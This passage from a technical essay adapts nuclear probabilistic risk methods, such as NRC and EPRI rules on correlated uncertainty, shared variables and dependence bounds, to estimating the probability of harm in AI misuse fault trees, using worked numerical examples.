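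Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers proposed changes to a plant's licence, describes how to show that the correlation doesn't matter. For example, the NRC accepts evidence that most of the contributing cut sets do not contain multiple events that rely on the same parameter. It also accepts a simple bounding analysis without a detailed treatment of uncertainty when a result is very small compared with the limit.

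EPRI likewise lets analysts use the point estimate if no dominant cut set contains correlated events, but warns that checking this may require an impractically detailed review. For a plant's basic risk model, it describes a fallback of taking the size of the correction from a study of a similar plant. EPRI doesn't recommend this, and it would be even harder to justify for AI because there are few finished studies to use.

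Under these rules, an AI harm tree could use a point estimate if most of its risk came from routes with no more than one capability-driven step. The five-level example would not qualify, because its only route has three such steps. Few trees built to study misuse of a particular model are likely to qualify.

Another, cruder nuclear rule sets a minimum probability. The NRC suggests that when analysts screen out accidents involving several human errors, they not put the joint probability of those errors below 1 in 100,000 unless a detailed study of their dependence justifies it. Such a floor is easy to apply, but 1 in 100,000 would be far too low for AI harm trees. In the two-state example, multiplying the five step probabilities gives exactly 1 in 100,000, while the true probability is 0.059.

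The NRC compares mean values with its limits, and the mean is the right figure here too, but it can be unrepresentative of a lopsided distribution. According to the NRC, the mean falls at around the 70th to 80th percentile in typical plant studies. In the five-level example, levels that together have 80% of the weight each have a probability of harm below 0.003, and the mean is over ten times that figure. Choi recommends reporting the corrected mean of each cut set and the effect of each correlated group as well as the corrected total. For an AI tree, that would show which routes are important because of capability.

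### Dependence that remains at a fixed level

The method assumes that steps are independent once capability is fixed. This is its weak point, because differences in attackers' skill or targets' defences can still make steps succeed or fail together.

*Correlated Boolean Operators* distinguishes two kinds of dependence. "Upper-level" dependence is between the uncertain probabilities, and shared doubt about capability can cause it. "Lower-level" dependence is between the events themselves when their probabilities are known. The paper finds that either kind can change the result greatly, and that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level. Nuclear engineers are an exception because they account for state-of-knowledge correlation, which is upper-level dependence. Averaging over capability corrects for upper-level dependence but not for lower-level dependence.

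An analyst can check whether an expert believes in such dependence by asking one extra question. In the table, step B has probability 0.30 at the high level. The analyst asks how likely B is at that level if the group has already completed A. If the expert answers 0.30, no further correction is needed. A higher answer means the expert infers something more from success at A, perhaps about the attacker or the target.

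When a factor besides capability affects several steps, the solution is to add it as a second shared variable. For example, suppose half of the targets are poorly defended. At the four lower capability levels, each step is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as in the table against a poorly defended target and half as likely against a well-defended one. At the top level, the multipliers are only 1.2 and 0.8 because the model usually succeeds anyway. Each step's average probability at each level stays the same.

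At the high capability level, the probability that all three steps succeed is now 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.675, or 0.182, against a poorly defended target and 0.007 against a well-defended one. The average is 0.095, up from 0.054. The probability of B given A is now 0.375, which is what the answer to the extra question should have been. Repeating the calculation at every capability level and averaging over the levels gives 0.040 for the whole route.

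In this example, leaving out the target understates the risk by a factor of 1.3, and leaving out capability as well raises that factor to 13. The relative sizes of these errors could be different for a model whose capability is well known and that many different groups use. The weights for the second variable can also change with the capability level, for instance if more capable models attract more skilled attackers.

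Each new variable multiplies the size of the table. Five capability levels, two kinds of target and two levels of attacker skill make twenty combinations. A computer can easily handle that many, but an expert can't sensibly give a separate answer for each. Asking for multipliers, as above, reduces the number of questions.

A single correlation might look simpler. *Correlated Boolean Operators* gives the formula for two events with probabilities a and b and correlation ρ:

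P(both) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The same correlation ρ has very different effects at different levels. For steps A and B, a ρ of 0.2 multiplies the joint probability by 1.07 at the top level, 1.4 at the high level and 15 at the lowest. The formula also covers only two events, and pairwise correlations don't determine the probability that three events all occur. A shared variable avoids both problems, and an expert can say what it stands for.

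### Why complete dependence is too strong

A cautious analyst might skip the second variable and assume that the steps depend on each other completely at each level. The probability of all three steps at a given level is then the probability of the least likely step. In the example, B is the least likely step at every level, so the total is B's marginal probability, 0.105.

| Assumption | Probability of all three steps | Share from the top level |
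|---|---|---|
| Shared capability only | 0.031 | 72% |
| Shared capability and target | 0.040 | 62% |
| Complete dependence at each level | 0.105 | 33% |

The upper limit of 0.105 is informative. If any dependence between the steps that remains at a fixed capability level is positive, the true probability lies between 0.031 and 0.105, a much narrower range than the marginal probabilities alone give.

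The probability of the hardest step alone is a poor estimate of the probability of harm, because using it assumes that any attacker who manages that step will certainly manage the others. It overstates the risk by the largest factor where capability is low. It raises the estimated probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 at the lowest capability level, but only from 0.45 to 0.70 at the top level.

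Assuming complete dependence distorts decisions as well as the total. Ruling out the top level would lower the calculated risk only from 0.105 to 0.074, so a test that removes most of the true risk would seem to remove less than a third. Defences would also seem less effective. If the steps are independent at each level, halving the attacker's chance at step C halves the true risk. Under complete dependence, it would lower the risk only from 0.105 to about 0.079, because at most levels C would still be at least as likely as B.
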